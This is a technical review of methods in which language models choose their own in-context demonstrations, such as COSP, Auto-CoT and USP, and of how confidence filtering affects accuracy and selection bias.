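The main alternative to COSP was Auto-CoT, which uses no confidence score (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*). A small language model turns each question into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the questions into groups, usually eight. Among the questions in each group with at most 60 tokens and a model-written answer of at most five steps, Auto-CoT picks the one nearest the group's centre and uses it, with its answer, as a demonstration.

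The groups are meant to keep similar mistakes apart. The team had first tried using the questions most similar to the test question as demonstrations. On MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems, GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) scored 82.8% with these and 86.2% with randomly chosen questions. Of the 128 problems GPT-3 had got wrong without demonstrations, it still failed 46.9% with similar demonstrations, but only 25.8% with random ones.

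In one example, a problem asks how long a chef needs to cook the rest of the potatoes. In the most similar demonstrations, GPT-3 had worked out the time for all the potatoes instead, and it repeated the mistake on the test question. Errors also clustered, and one of the eight groups of questions had an error rate of 52.3%. Taking one question from each group limits how many demonstrations can share a mistake.

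On ten reasoning datasets, Auto-CoT matched or beat handwritten demonstrations with this version of GPT-3. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, it scored 47.9%, compared with 46.9% for handwritten demonstrations and 40.7% with no demonstrations. With OpenAI's Codex model, handwritten demonstrations scored higher on MultiArith, at 96.8% against 93.2% for Auto-CoT. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy on MultiArith did not drop much even when half of Auto-CoT's demonstrations were wrong.

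### COSP and Auto-CoT on the same models

Wan's team compared the two methods on four arithmetic and two commonsense datasets. Every method in this table used 14 attempts per question and a majority vote.

| Model | No demonstrations | Auto-CoT | COSP | Five handwritten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-62B | 55.9% | 49.6% | 66.3% | 66.4% |
| PaLM-540B | 80.3% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 83.0% |
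| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |

COSP matched or slightly outperformed handwritten demonstrations without using any labels. But voting improved accuracy more than the demonstrations did. On PaLM-62B, a single answer without demonstrations averaged 37.0%. Voting over 14 attempts raised that to 55.9%, and COSP added another 10.4 points. On PaLM-540B, voting added about 18 points and COSP added 3.5.

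Auto-CoT's results were much less stable than COSP's. On MultiArith, Auto-CoT cut PaLM-62B's accuracy from 67.2% to 9.4%, while COSP raised it to 85.0%. On AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems, all five demonstrations that Auto-CoT chose for GPT-3 were wrong. One of them added seven lemons and nine lemons to get 14. Accuracy fell from 43.5% to 31.9%. COSP's five demonstrations were all correct, and accuracy rose from 43.5% to 61.5%.

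These results limit the earlier finding that wrong demonstrations do little harm. Wan and colleagues found that this harm was small for larger models and easier tasks. PaLM-540B's errors were more often small slips in otherwise sound reasoning, whereas weaker models more often produced repetition or nonsense, which made worse demonstrations.

The type of question also mattered. Across the three models, COSP beat Auto-CoT in 11 of 12 comparisons on arithmetic but only two of six on commonsense. The commonsense questions are either yes/no or have five options, so answers are more likely to agree by chance, and entropy separated right answers from wrong ones less well than it did in arithmetic. For yes/no questions, the team suggested also measuring agreement among the lines of reasoning, but did not test this.

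COSP can choose demonstrations with correct answers but bad reasoning. In one that it chose for GPT-3, the question is what a woodworker had to do with rough wood. The answer, "sanded", is correct, but in the reasoning the woodworker petrifies the wood first and warps it afterwards. COSP still raised GPT-3's accuracy on that dataset from 29.2% to 55.4%, so demonstrations with poor reasoning can help, perhaps because they show the expected form of the answer.

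In an ablation on MultiArith with PaLM-62B, each part of COSP improved accuracy, including the diversity penalty and the vote over both rounds. But the researchers did not test randomly chosen demonstrations. They argued that COSP beat Auto-CoT, which had already beaten random choice. That argument fails for PaLM-62B, because Auto-CoT beat random choice on a different model. Auto-CoT scored 9.4% on MultiArith here, so random choice could easily have done better. The COSP results therefore don't show how much the entropy score contributes.

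### Where COSP failed

COSP did worse than using no demonstrations in only one of 18 combinations of model and dataset: GPT-3's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 10.2% to 8.7%. Most of the selected demonstrations were wrong. In one, a fundraiser has collected $2,100 of a $6,300 goal in three hours, and the question is how many hours it will take in total to reach the goal. The right answer is nine, but the demonstration gives three.

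Low starting accuracy makes such failures likely even if agreement is informative. Suppose right answers are four times as likely as wrong ones to get all seven votes. If the model gets 70% of questions right, about 90% of its unanimous answers will be right, but if it gets 10% right, only about 31% will be.

Wan and colleagues then put five labelled examples in the prompt from the start and let COSP add three of its own. GPT-3 scored 17.7%. They explain that the labelled examples restored the link between agreement and correctness. However, the five labelled examples alone gave 16.7%, so the self-generated ones added only one percentage point. On PaLM-62B they added half a point.

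Using more demonstrations did not solve the problem of hard questions either. A variant called COSP+ used as many as eight demonstrations for the questions on which the first seven attempts disagreed most. On PaLM-62B, it improved accuracy slightly on five datasets, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 30.2% to 28.2% because the additional demonstrations contained more errors. The average over the six datasets hardly changed.

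Correct demonstrations can also do harm, which is why COSP has a repetition penalty. In one test, PaLM-62B had to work out how much money Henry has left if he starts with $11, gets $18 more and spends $10. The demonstration solved a similar problem correctly but repeated the same sentence several times. PaLM then wrote "He had 11 dollars" over and over and never reached an answer. Without the repetition in the demonstration, it correctly answered $19.

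### What USP changed

COSP needs answers that a program can compare and count, which rules out tasks such as summarisation. USP therefore uses a different confidence score for each of three types of task.

For classification, the model answers each question once, and USP computes the entropy of the model's label probabilities. Like confident bootstrapping, USP takes equal numbers of demonstrations for each label. Sometimes the model never predicts one of the labels, such as "neither" in a task with the options true, false and neither. To complete the set of labels, USP then takes the questions where the missing label's probability was higher than on other questions and attaches that label to them, even though the model predicted a different one.

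For short answers, USP samples six responses and computes normalised entropy as COSP does. For long texts, where even a confident model rarely writes the same thing twice, it averages the word overlap between all pairs of six responses:

score = average of ROUGE(response i, response j) over all pairs

ROUGE is a standard measure of overlap between two texts, so a high average means the model keeps writing nearly the same text. USP uses this score only to choose the questions. The model then writes one new response to each, taking the most probable token at every step.

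The team had to correct this score because some of the outputs PaLM was most confident in did not do the task. When asked for a summary, PaLM sometimes continued the article or produced other text instead, almost identically each time. These outputs made very poor demonstrations, so USP discards any response that scores more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile. This works only while such outputs are rare. If a model failed to attempt the task on half the questions, the high scores of those outputs would shift the quartiles and the rule would no longer remove them.

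USP also takes less compute than COSP. It draws its demonstrations from 64 unlabelled questions per task. This takes 64 model calls for a classification task and 384 for a task of either of the other two types, where USP samples several responses to each question. In the second round, the model answers each question once, without a vote. USP keeps COSP's diversity penalty and its weight of 0.2.

### How much of the gain random choice gives

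Unlike the COSP experiments, the USP experiments included a baseline that picks demonstrations at random from the model's own answers. The baseline otherwise follows the same procedure as USP, including equal numbers per label, so the difference in performance between USP and the baseline shows the combined effect of the confidence score and the diversity penalty.

| Tasks and model | No demonstrations | Random choice | Auto-CoT | USP | Labelled demonstrations |
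|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 classification tasks, PaLM-540B (accuracy) | 68.2 | 72.5 | 72.6 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| 5 short-answer tasks, PaLM-540B (exact match) | 52.4 | 58.9 | 58.5 | 60.6 | 62.0 |
| 2 summarisation tasks, PaLM-540B (ROUGE-1) | 19.3 | 19.6 | 17.3 | 24.9 | 26.7 |
| 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, PaLM 2-M (accuracy) | 49.5 | 52.0 | 52.6 | 54.2 | 60.4 |

Most of USP's benefit in classification came from having self-generated demonstrations at all. On PaLM-540B, USP gained 5.6 points over no demonstrations, and randomly chosen self-generated demonstrations gained 4.3, about three quarters as much. Random choice did slightly better than USP on four of the 15 tasks. It achieved a similar share of the gain on PaLM-62B, where USP gained 2.8 points and random choice 2.2.

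On short answers, random choice also gave about four fifths of USP's gain over using no demonstrations, though the gap between USP and random choice varied widely. On a set of questions from web searches, USP scored 25.6%, random choice 20.5% and no demonstrations 10.3%. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, every kind of demonstration lowered accuracy, and USP's lowered it most, from 78.7% to 75.0%. On BIG-Bench Hard, where the model reasoned before answering, random choice gave just over half of USP's gain.

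Summarisation looks like the strongest case for the confidence score because random choice barely improved ROUGE-1, though nearly all of USP's advantage came from one of the two datasets. USP scored 30.5 on WikiLingua and random choice 21.2, while on XSum the scores were 19.3 and 18.0. The result also depends on the measure, since random choice gave about 60% of USP's gain on BLEURT, which uses a trained model to compare a text with a reference. The summarisation prompts had room for only one demonstration, so selection may matter more here because no other demonstration could offset a bad one.

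### Larger gains where the model starts out unsure

USP helped more on tasks where the model was less confident at first, both for PaLM-540B on classification and for PaLM 2-M on BIG-Bench Hard. Wan and colleagues found this by comparing the improvement on each task with the model's average confidence score over the task's 64 unlabelled questions. They reason that a model that is already confident has less to learn from demonstrations, which may even lower its accuracy. A team without labels could use average confidence to guess whether USP is worth running.

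It would be a rough guide, though. The team measured gains relative to the starting accuracy, so a rise from 20% to 25% counts as a 25% gain, while a rise from 80% to 85% counts as about 6%. This makes gains look larger on hard tasks, where confidence is usually low. GPT-3's failure on GSM8K also shows that a task can be too hard for the method. Even when low average confidence leaves room for improvement, the method needs the few most confident answers to be mostly right.

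Adding a labelled example can improve USP's results too. On BIG-Bench Hard, PaLM 2-M scored 51.2% with one labelled example and 54.2% with three demonstrations chosen by USP. With one labelled example and two USP demonstrations, it scored 55.8%, about halfway between its scores with one and three labelled examples.

### Later versions on newer models

Later work has mainly changed the number of demonstrations. Gu and colleagues used up to 2,000 in one prompt with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, selecting them mostly by the model's stated confidence. Accuracy typically peaked at 500 to 1,000 demonstrations for classification and 100 to 200 for translation, then declined. Correctly labelled demonstrations continued to help beyond those numbers, so the team attributes the decline to accumulated errors.

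They also tested self-generated demonstrations without the filter, and these fell short of the baseline of up to 16 labelled examples in 20 of 32 settings. With the filter, the demonstrations matched or beat the baseline on every task. The comparison somewhat favours the method, because the team reported the best result from several prompt sizes for each task.

With no labelled examples, GPT-4o-mini gained an average of 11.4% of its starting score across 16 datasets. Excluding one task about dates, where accuracy rose from 40% to 65%, the average gain falls to 7.9%. The figure for that task is doubtful because the paper also lists 42% and 79% for what appears to be the same method and model.

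The experiments support USP's use of different scores for different tasks. Agreement among samples did best on four of the five classification datasets with each model, while stated confidence did best on all six translation tasks. Neither was consistently better on reasoning. The team left Auto-CoT out of the main comparison because it had done poorly in early trials. Auto-CoT's limit of five reasoning steps would exclude most answers to the harder maths problems in use by then. The team did not run COSP or USP, so the results don't show how well the original procedures would work on GPT-4o.

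Weak models remain a problem. *From Cross-Task Examples to In-Task Prompts* (2025) reports that Self-ICL and SG-ICL, which don't filter by confidence, performed poorly with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The model struggled to understand the tasks from their descriptions and so could not write good demonstrations.

Even a perfect filter for right answers would not remove every bad demonstration. When Ye and colleagues used an answer key to choose demonstrations for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, its accuracy on questions about dates was 53.6%, compared with 70.8% when it reasoned without demonstrations. Their stricter filter, which also tests the reasoning on similar problems, raised accuracy to 62.8%.

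A different approach raises the model's confidence in demonstrations that are already in the prompt. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) starts with correctly labelled demonstrations and adjusts the vectors that represent them inside the model, so that the model gives their answers a higher probability. Over 12 tasks, average accuracy rose from 67% to 71% on Llama 3.1-8B and from 65% to 72% on Qwen3-4B. But on a true/false task about duplicates, Qwen's confidence in the demonstrated answers rose sharply while its accuracy on new questions rose only from 73% to 75%.

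## How much accuracy comes from keeping only confident answers

In the USP experiments on PaLM-540B, randomly chosen self-generated demonstrations gave about three quarters of the gain in classification, and the confidence score and diversity penalty together added the remaining quarter or so. Two later studies of confidence filtering seem to conflict. In one, which used true/false questions and Llama 3.1 base models, the filter made little difference after two rounds. In the other, which tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on tasks with many labels or open-ended answers, adding unfiltered demonstrations often gave worse results than adding none.

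### Base models on true/false questions

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues separately tested some components of a more elaborate method, internal coherence maximization, to learn why it worked. In each of four tasks, the model labels a claim True or False. In GSM8K, the claim is that a proposed solution to a maths problem is correct. In Alpaca, it is that one of two replies to a user is better, and in TruthfulQA, that an answer to a question about a common misconception is true. The fourth task is the one about the gender of blog authors. They used the 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter model for the rest.

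| Method | Labels on the demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | No demonstrations |
| Random labels | Half True and half False, assigned at random |
| Bootstrapping | The model's predictions from the previous round, drawn at random, half True and half False |
| Confident bootstrapping | The 64 most confident True and 64 most confident False predictions out of 512 |
| Consistent bootstrapping | The model's predictions, corrected so that they don't contradict each other |
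| Ground truth | The dataset's own labels |

Bootstrapping ran for two rounds. The model's zero-shot predictions became the labels in prompts with eight demonstrations, and its predictions from those prompts became the labels in the final prompts, with 128 demonstrations. The team reported each method's result as a share of the gap between no demonstrations and many correct ones:

share recovered = (method − zero-shot) / (ground truth − zero-shot)

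Two demonstrations with random labels recovered 53% to 93% of the gap on the three main datasets, and consistent bootstrapping recovered 83% to 100%. More than half of the benefit of demonstrations therefore didn't depend on correct labels. On the blog task, however, random labels made the model significantly less accurate than it was zero-shot. One round of bootstrapping matched ground-truth labels there, but ground-truth labels were only about three points better than zero-shot.

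Keeping only confident answers improved accuracy on TruthfulQA after one round but made little difference on GSM8K and Alpaca. With more rounds, it was not much better than plain bootstrapping on any of the three.

### Why the filter added so little

A confidence filter can only help if the labels it keeps are more accurate than the rest, and if more accurate labels lead to better answers. As a rough approximation:

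gain from the filter ≈ (accuracy of kept labels − accuracy of all labels) × (gain per point of label accuracy)

Both factors were small on GSM8K. The filter keeps 128 of 512 predictions, and Shrivastava and colleagues found that the most confident quarter of the zero-shot predictions was only slightly more accurate than average. With four randomly labelled demonstrations, the model's accuracy was about 61%, roughly ten points above zero-shot. Its zero-shot accuracy was therefore near 51%, on a test where guessing gives 50%.

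For the second factor, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at about 61% with random labels, half of which are right, and reached about 68% with ground-truth labels. A 50-point increase in label accuracy therefore raised final accuracy by about seven points, or 0.14 points for each point of label accuracy. At that rate, if the filter raised label accuracy from 55% to 60% (invented figures, since the study describes the difference only in words), final accuracy would rise by 0.7 points.

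On Alpaca, the most confident quarter was also only slightly more accurate than average, and label accuracy mattered even less. A single demonstration with a random label scored within one point of several correctly labelled ones, so even a perfect filter could barely have improved the score. On TruthfulQA, the most confident quarter was significantly more accurate than average, and TruthfulQA was the only one of the three where the filter helped after one round.

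This estimate assumes that accuracy rises steadily with label quality and that the model's own mistakes do no more harm than random ones. The second assumption is doubtful, because a model's mistakes often have a common cause. Still, label quality also made little difference in other experiments on simple tasks. In *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025), DeepSeek-LLM-7B scored about 89.5% on the sentiment of film reviews whether the demonstrations had the model's labels, correct labels or random ones. It scored about 74.2% on a second sentiment dataset in all three cases.

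Accurate labels don't guarantee a gain on reasoning problems either. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (He, Liu and Sanchez, 2026) kept questions on which the model's sampled answers mostly agreed and used them, with the model's reasoning, as demonstrations.

| Dataset | Questions kept | Kept answers that were right | Accuracy without demonstrations | Accuracy with them |
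|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 35 of 45 | 97.1% | 88% | 86% |
| SVAMP | 81 of 90 | 96.3% | 90% | 92% |
| GSM8K | 81 of 90 | 91.4% | 89% | 90% |
| MultiArith | 90 of 90 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These were pilot tests on 50 or 100 questions, so each change is only one or two questions. The model's accuracy was also nearly perfect to begin with. The team suggests that correct demonstrations may fail to help because they are irrelevant to the test question, but choosing demonstrations worded similarly to the question did no better than choosing at random. The team did not run the experiment without the filter, so the results cannot show whether the filter prevented any harm.

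### More rounds in place of a filter

On TruthfulQA, the filter's advantage mostly disappeared with a second round. This is probably because the second round replaces the zero-shot labels with predictions made with demonstrations in the prompt, which gives plain bootstrapping more accurate labels without discarding any. On GSM8K, accuracy barely rose until the second round, which makes sense if the first round's labels were little better than random. Starting from random labels instead of zero-shot predictions also made little difference. Further rounds or more demonstrations added at most one or two points.

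*Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (Gadetsky, Atanov et al., 2025) reports a much larger gain from repeated rounds without a confidence filter. In each round, the model answers questions with randomly drawn examples of its earlier answers in the prompt, and the new answers replace the old ones. On GSM8K, this raised Qwen2.5-Math's accuracy by 39 points over zero-shot, close to its accuracy with correct demonstrations.

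They show that these rounds indirectly increase the joint probability of all the answers, which is built from terms of the form

log p(answer n | question n, other questions with their answers)

On this account, a mistake that doesn't fit the other answers becomes less likely in the next round, so the process can correct it without filtering, but it doesn't correct mistakes that fit together. In the extreme case, giving every question the same label can also have a high joint probability, because a model that sees only "True" in its prompt will tend to answer "True". When Gadetsky and colleagues trained a model's weights on this objective, they had to add a term that rewards a spread of answers. Drawing equal numbers of True and False demonstrations partly protects against the same problem.

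### Comparing answers to the same question

Removing contradictions helped more than selecting confident answers. Two solutions to a maths problem with different numerical answers cannot both be right. If the model labels both True, the consistency rule keeps True for the higher-scoring solution and any others with the same numerical answer, and changes the rest to False. On Alpaca, the rule compares the claims "reply A is better" and "reply B is better", and labels the higher-scoring one True and the other False.

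This rule also uses confidence, but it compares scores only among answers to the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions don't matter. On GSM8K and Alpaca, though not on TruthfulQA, fine-tuning on zero-shot labels corrected this way almost matched fine-tuning on ground-truth labels. The rule needs several candidate answers to each question, which may not be available in practice, so the team applied it to the training labels but not to the test predictions.

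On TruthfulQA the rule leaks information about the correct labels, because it requires two answers to get the same predicted label exactly when their ground-truth labels match. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all answers to a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host the national government. All four have the same label, so the rule effectively reveals that they are either all true or all false. If the model correctly labels one as false, it gets the other three right as well. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the rule to match the earlier experiments and warn that it may have inflated the results. The top of the 83% to 100% range therefore isn't firm evidence of what a model can do without labels, at least for this dataset.

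### Larger training sets

The same study also used self-generated labels for fine-tuning. The model labelled 512 examples, trained on them, and labelled the next 512 with its updated weights, until it had gone through the whole training set three times. With random labels in the labelling prompts, this closed 62% to 96% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on ground truth, while consistent bootstrapping closed 91% to 99%.

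Those runs used about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000, accuracy on GSM8K and Alpaca rose by about ten points for ground-truth fine-tuning. The label-free methods improved by less, in most cases not at all, or collapsed to about 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Fixing the labels in advance prevented the collapse, but the methods that started from random labels or bootstrapping still did not improve with the larger set. The team's explanation is that a small fine-tuning run mostly brings out what a model can already do, while a larger one teaches it something new. On that view, recovering nearly all of the gap on 2,000 examples is a fairly weak test of a method.

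### GPT-4o with hundreds of demonstrations

Gu and colleagues started from a different baseline. Their method, Naive-SemiICL, puts labelled demonstrations in the prompt (usually 16, but fewer on some reasoning tasks) and has the model answer a pool of unlabelled questions and state its confidence in each answer. It then draws new demonstrations from the answers at or above the 90th percentile of confidence and adds them to the original labelled ones in the final prompt.

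They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 16 datasets, for 32 settings in total. The five classification tasks include sorting bank customers' queries into 77 intents and news events into 100 types. Six tasks are translations from English into languages with little training text, such as Fijian and Tuvan, and five are reasoning tasks. With the filter, the method scored on average 9.94% higher, in relative terms, than the labelled demonstrations alone. Without the filter, it scored lower than the labelled demonstrations alone in 20 settings. Its prompt included those same demonstrations, so these results suggest that adding self-generated ones often did harm.

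The team also ran a version with no labelled examples and attributes its whole advantage over zero-shot prompting to the quality of the filter, but this comparison also includes the effect of having any demonstrations at all, which was large in the Llama experiments. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with unfiltered demonstrations.

Self-generated demonstrations helped less when more labels were available. On three tasks, the average improvement was 10.49% with 64 labelled examples and 4.73% with 500.

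### Did the filter keep only a tenth?

A cutoff at the 90th percentile should leave a tenth of the pool, but the best results often used far more demonstrations than that.

| Dataset | Unlabelled pool | A tenth of the pool | Best number, GPT-4o-mini | Best number, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 5,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| CLINC, two tasks | 5,000 | 500 | 2,000 on both | 500 and 1,000 |
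| FewEvent | about 4,240 | 424 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Financial PhraseBank | about 4,640 | 464 | 500 | 100 |
| Six translation tasks | 997 | 100 | 64 to 150 | 100 to 200 |

Ties are probably the explanation, because the rule keeps every answer at or above the cutoff and models tend to state round numbers. If 40% of the answers have a stated confidence of 0.95 or more, a cutoff of 0.95 keeps all of them. The filter must have kept at least 40% of the pool of 5,000 to supply 2,000 different demonstrations, so it was looser than confident bootstrapping, which kept a quarter. The experiments therefore suggest that removing the less confident answers helps, but they don't show that a strict filter is necessary.

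The table also shows an exception to the finding that classification accuracy usually peaked at 500 to 1,000 demonstrations. GPT-4o-mini did best with 2,000, the largest number tested, on three of the five tasks, so the peak could lie higher. The preprint called the rise in accuracy with more demonstrations a scaling law. The published version, *Many-Shot Scaling of In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Demonstrations* (Gu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), instead uses the phrase "consistent scaling behaviors", which is a better description because accuracy often falls after rising.

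### Small test sets and a favourable choice of size

The classification and translation tests used 200 examples each, the maths test 150, and the other reasoning tests 99 or 100. At 75% accuracy on 200 questions, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is about three points. The main comparisons averaged three trials and the rest used one. The paper's reported errors, mostly below one point, measure variation between repeated trials on the same questions, not the uncertainty from having so few questions. Testing two methods on the same questions removes only some of that uncertainty.

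The choice of prompt size is a bigger problem. Gu and colleagues reported the best of five or six sizes for each task and describe no separate validation set for choosing it. If the extra demonstrations had no effect and all differences were independent noise, the best of six sizes would still beat a single baseline run about six times in seven. Across all 32 settings, with five sizes for translation and reasoning, the method would beat the baseline about 27 times. Matching or beating the baseline in every setting is therefore weaker evidence for the method than it sounds.

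The paper doesn't specify whether the unfiltered version had the same choice of sizes. If it did, falling short in 20 settings is strong evidence that unfiltered demonstrations did harm. If it was run at only one size, noise alone would produce about 16 shortfalls. An average improvement of nearly 10% is probably too large for noise and selection to explain, so the filtered demonstrations very likely helped, but it is much less certain how much of that improvement came from the filter.

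The choice of confidence score made a smaller difference. In classification with GPT-4o-mini, selecting answers by agreement among ten samples gave an average accuracy of 81.3%, compared with 79.5% for stated confidence. With GPT-4o, the averages were 84.2% and 83.9%. Stated confidence needs only one query per question, so agreement may not be worth ten times the sampling. For translation, the team also tried translating the output back into English and measuring its similarity to the original. This did slightly worse on average than asking the model for its confidence.

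### How both results can be right

The two studies measured the filter against different baselines. The Llama base models started with no demonstrations, so almost any example helped by showing them the task and the form of the answer. GPT-4o is trained to follow instructions, and its classification prompts listed the possible labels and usually included 16 correct examples. Further demonstrations added little information about the format, so their value depended more on whether their answers were right. Unfiltered demonstrations could easily beat zero-shot prompting and still be worse than 16 correct examples.

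The number of labels probably mattered too. A random label is right half the time when there are two options and about 1% of the time when there are 77. With True and False, the model mainly has to infer which question it is answering. With 77 kinds of banking query, it also has to learn how the dataset distinguishes, say, reports that a card hasn't arrived from questions about how long delivery takes. Wrong labels make such distinctions harder to learn. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on this task rose from 61.5% with no demonstrations to 78.0% with filtered ones, which suggests there was a lot to learn from examples. In translation, the model learns from the wording of the answer itself, so a bad demonstration can teach it wrong words and grammar.

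The number of rounds also differed. In the Llama experiments, a second round made the filter mostly redundant, while Naive-SemiICL labels its pool only once. Nobody has tested whether a second unfiltered round would have fixed the 20 settings where GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini fell short. Gadetsky and colleagues also improved GPT-4o with unfiltered rounds, which suggests that a second round might have helped in some of those settings.

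In *VIOLA*, Fujii, Saito and Hachiuma (2026) argue that a long prompt can average out wrong labels, but a prompt with videos has room for only a few demonstrations, so a single mistake can do serious damage. They therefore keep only predictions above the 95th percentile of confidence, use confidence again when choosing examples for each test question, and include the confidence scores in the prompt. In the GPT-4o experiments, however, long prompts did not average out the errors, and accuracy eventually fell as self-generated demonstrations were added.

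### Unbalanced and unanswerable questions

Both studies drew demonstrations evenly across the predicted labels, at least for classification. This suited the data in the Llama experiments, where the training sets were about half True and half False. Even sampling would work badly for detecting something rare. If 1% of 512 computer commands are malicious, the pool contains about five. If 64 demonstrations must be labelled "malicious", at least 58 or 59 of those labels will be wrong, however well the confidence scores rank the answers.

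Canavan and colleagues tested plain bootstrapping and other label-free methods on such data, with training sets in which 99% or 100% of the command sequences were safe. None of the methods that used these training sets reached an AUROC above 0.75. Canavan and colleagues did not test the confidence filter, but with equal quotas it would face the same shortage of malicious examples.

A confidence filter should be most useful when the pool contains questions the model cannot answer, because it could leave those out. Canavan and colleagues tested whether confidence allows this by mixing solutions to maths problems with political claims about what ought to be done, which have no agreed true or false label. Ideally, the scores for the political claims would be near the middle, and nearly all the variation in scores would come from the maths. With every label-free method they tested, including bootstrapping,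 maths contributed less than 60% of the variation, where 50% would mean equal confidence on both kinds of claim. A filter using those scores would let many of the political claims into the prompt, each labelled True or False with high confidence.

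## How the confident answers differ from the rest

People use a confidence filter to raise the share of right answers, but it also changes which questions and labels reach the prompt. This change is selection bias, the difference between two distributions:

P(question, label | confidence ≥ threshold) and P(question, label)

The left distribution covers the examples that pass the filter, and the right one covers the whole set. A rule that keeps the 64 most confident answers also has a threshold, which is the confidence of the 64th answer.

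The same comparison works for any kind of example, such as long questions or answers of "True":

share among kept examples = share in the whole set × P(kept | kind) / P(kept)

If 60% of one kind of example passes the confidence filter, compared with 37% of all examples, that kind's share grows by a factor of about 1.6. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) proved that all groups pass at the same rate at every threshold if and only if the confidence score is statistically independent of the group. A useful score depends on whether the answer is right, so the filter will usually also change the mix of any traits associated with right answers, such as difficulty or topic.

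### What passes most often

Easy questions pass more often than hard ones. Suppose a pool has 500 of each, and 300 easy questions pass but only 50 hard ones. The share of hard questions falls from 50% to 14%.

"Easy" here means easy for the model, so a person reading the selected questions may not notice that they are the easy ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks from the results of thousands of language models. Most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little or no correlation with these estimates. The number of reasoning steps in GSM8K was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.49.

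Losing the hard questions can also make the task less clear. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares correctly labelled demonstrations that fit several possible rules with demonstrations that fit only one. On both tasks, two Qwen models were more accurate with the single-rule demonstrations, and the gap generally grew from two to eight demonstrations. In the earlier five-claim example, only claims on which popular belief is wrong can show whether the task is about truth or popular belief. If the model is unsure about those claims, the filter drops them, and adding more easy claims won't show which rule applies.

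The filter also favours any label to which the model assigns inflated probabilities. If 300 "True" answers pass but only 100 "False" ones do, "True" becomes the more common label in the prompt, and the model may predict it even more often in the next round.

Near-duplicates tend to pass the confidence filter together because similar questions get similar scores. A model that is confident about one bank customer's question on card delivery will probably be confident about 20 rewordings of it. Even if all 20 answers are right, they leave less room for demonstrations on other topics.

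Familiar wording can raise confidence without making the answer any more likely to be right. Sahoo and colleagues measured a similar effect in models that classify images by comparing them with short text descriptions. The models had to tell water birds from land birds, and a common confidence score, the gap between the top two classes, depended partly on whether the background suited the bird. At a threshold set to keep 80% of the images, the share kept from the worst-affected group was 13 to 22 percentage points lower than the share kept overall. A stock phrase in a question could have the same effect as a matching background, though the experiment did not include text questions.

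Changing the score did not reliably solve the problem. Using the top class's score alone cut the gap to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the error rate among kept images by about 2 points. On a second dataset, with 60 object categories in six settings, the same change narrowed the gap by at most 4 points and raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points.

### Higher accuracy and more uniform errors

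The filter can also favour some errors over others. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, of which 700 are right, 200 are scattered errors with no common cause, and 100 are instances of one systematic error. The model's confidence is usually low for the scattered errors but often high for the systematic one.

| | Number of predictions | Share of all predictions | Number kept | Pass rate | Share of kept predictions |
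|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 70% | 300 | 43% | 81% |
| Scattered errors | 200 | 20% | 10 | 5% | 3% |
| Systematic error | 100 | 10% | 60 | 60% | 16% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% | 370 | 37% | 100% |

The filter raises accuracy from 70% to 81%, but the systematic error grows from 10% to 16% of the examples, and its share of all errors rises from a third to 86%. Average accuracy can therefore improve while the remaining errors become more uniform.

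This makes a prompt more likely to contain several demonstrations with the same mistake. The chance that at least two of 16 randomly chosen demonstrations contain the systematic error is about one half when they come from all 1,000 predictions, and about three quarters when they come from the 370 kept predictions.

Uniform errors have the advantage of being easier for people to find. Someone checking 50 kept predictions would find nine or ten errors on average, about eight of them the same mistake, and correcting that mistake would remove most of the errors. This doesn't help on tasks where people can't tell which answers are right, or where they make the same mistake themselves.

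### Groups that the threshold makes worse

The effect of filtering on accuracy depends on the type of question. Suppose 140 of the 1,000 questions tend to produce the systematic error, and the model answers 40 of them correctly. If 70 of the 140 answers pass the threshold and 10 of those are correct, filtering lowers accuracy on these questions from 29% (40 of 140) to 14% (10 of 70). On the other 860 questions, accuracy rises from 77% to 97%.

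Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in selective classification, where a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, they tested five datasets of images and text, and raising the threshold improved average accuracy on all of them. But when a model judged hair colour in photos of celebrities, accuracy fell in the group where it had started lowest. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, answering only the half of the examples with the highest confidence raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

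Their explanation uses the margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and the negative of its confidence when it is wrong. If a group's margins follow a bell curve, raising the confidence threshold increases accuracy when the group starts above 50% and lowers it when the group starts below 50%. In the second case, the curve is centred below zero, so the most confident answers are mostly wrong. Real margins are often lopsided, and in three of the datasets accuracy in the worst group rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

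Low starting accuracy does not fully explain the disparity. Jones and colleagues compared each threshold with a hypothetical rule that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them without regard to group. The worst groups did substantially worse under the real thresholds because they had disproportionately many confident errors. Training the models to do equally well in every group largely fixed this. But that training required group labels and correct answers, and someone running the selection loop on unlabelled questions has neither.

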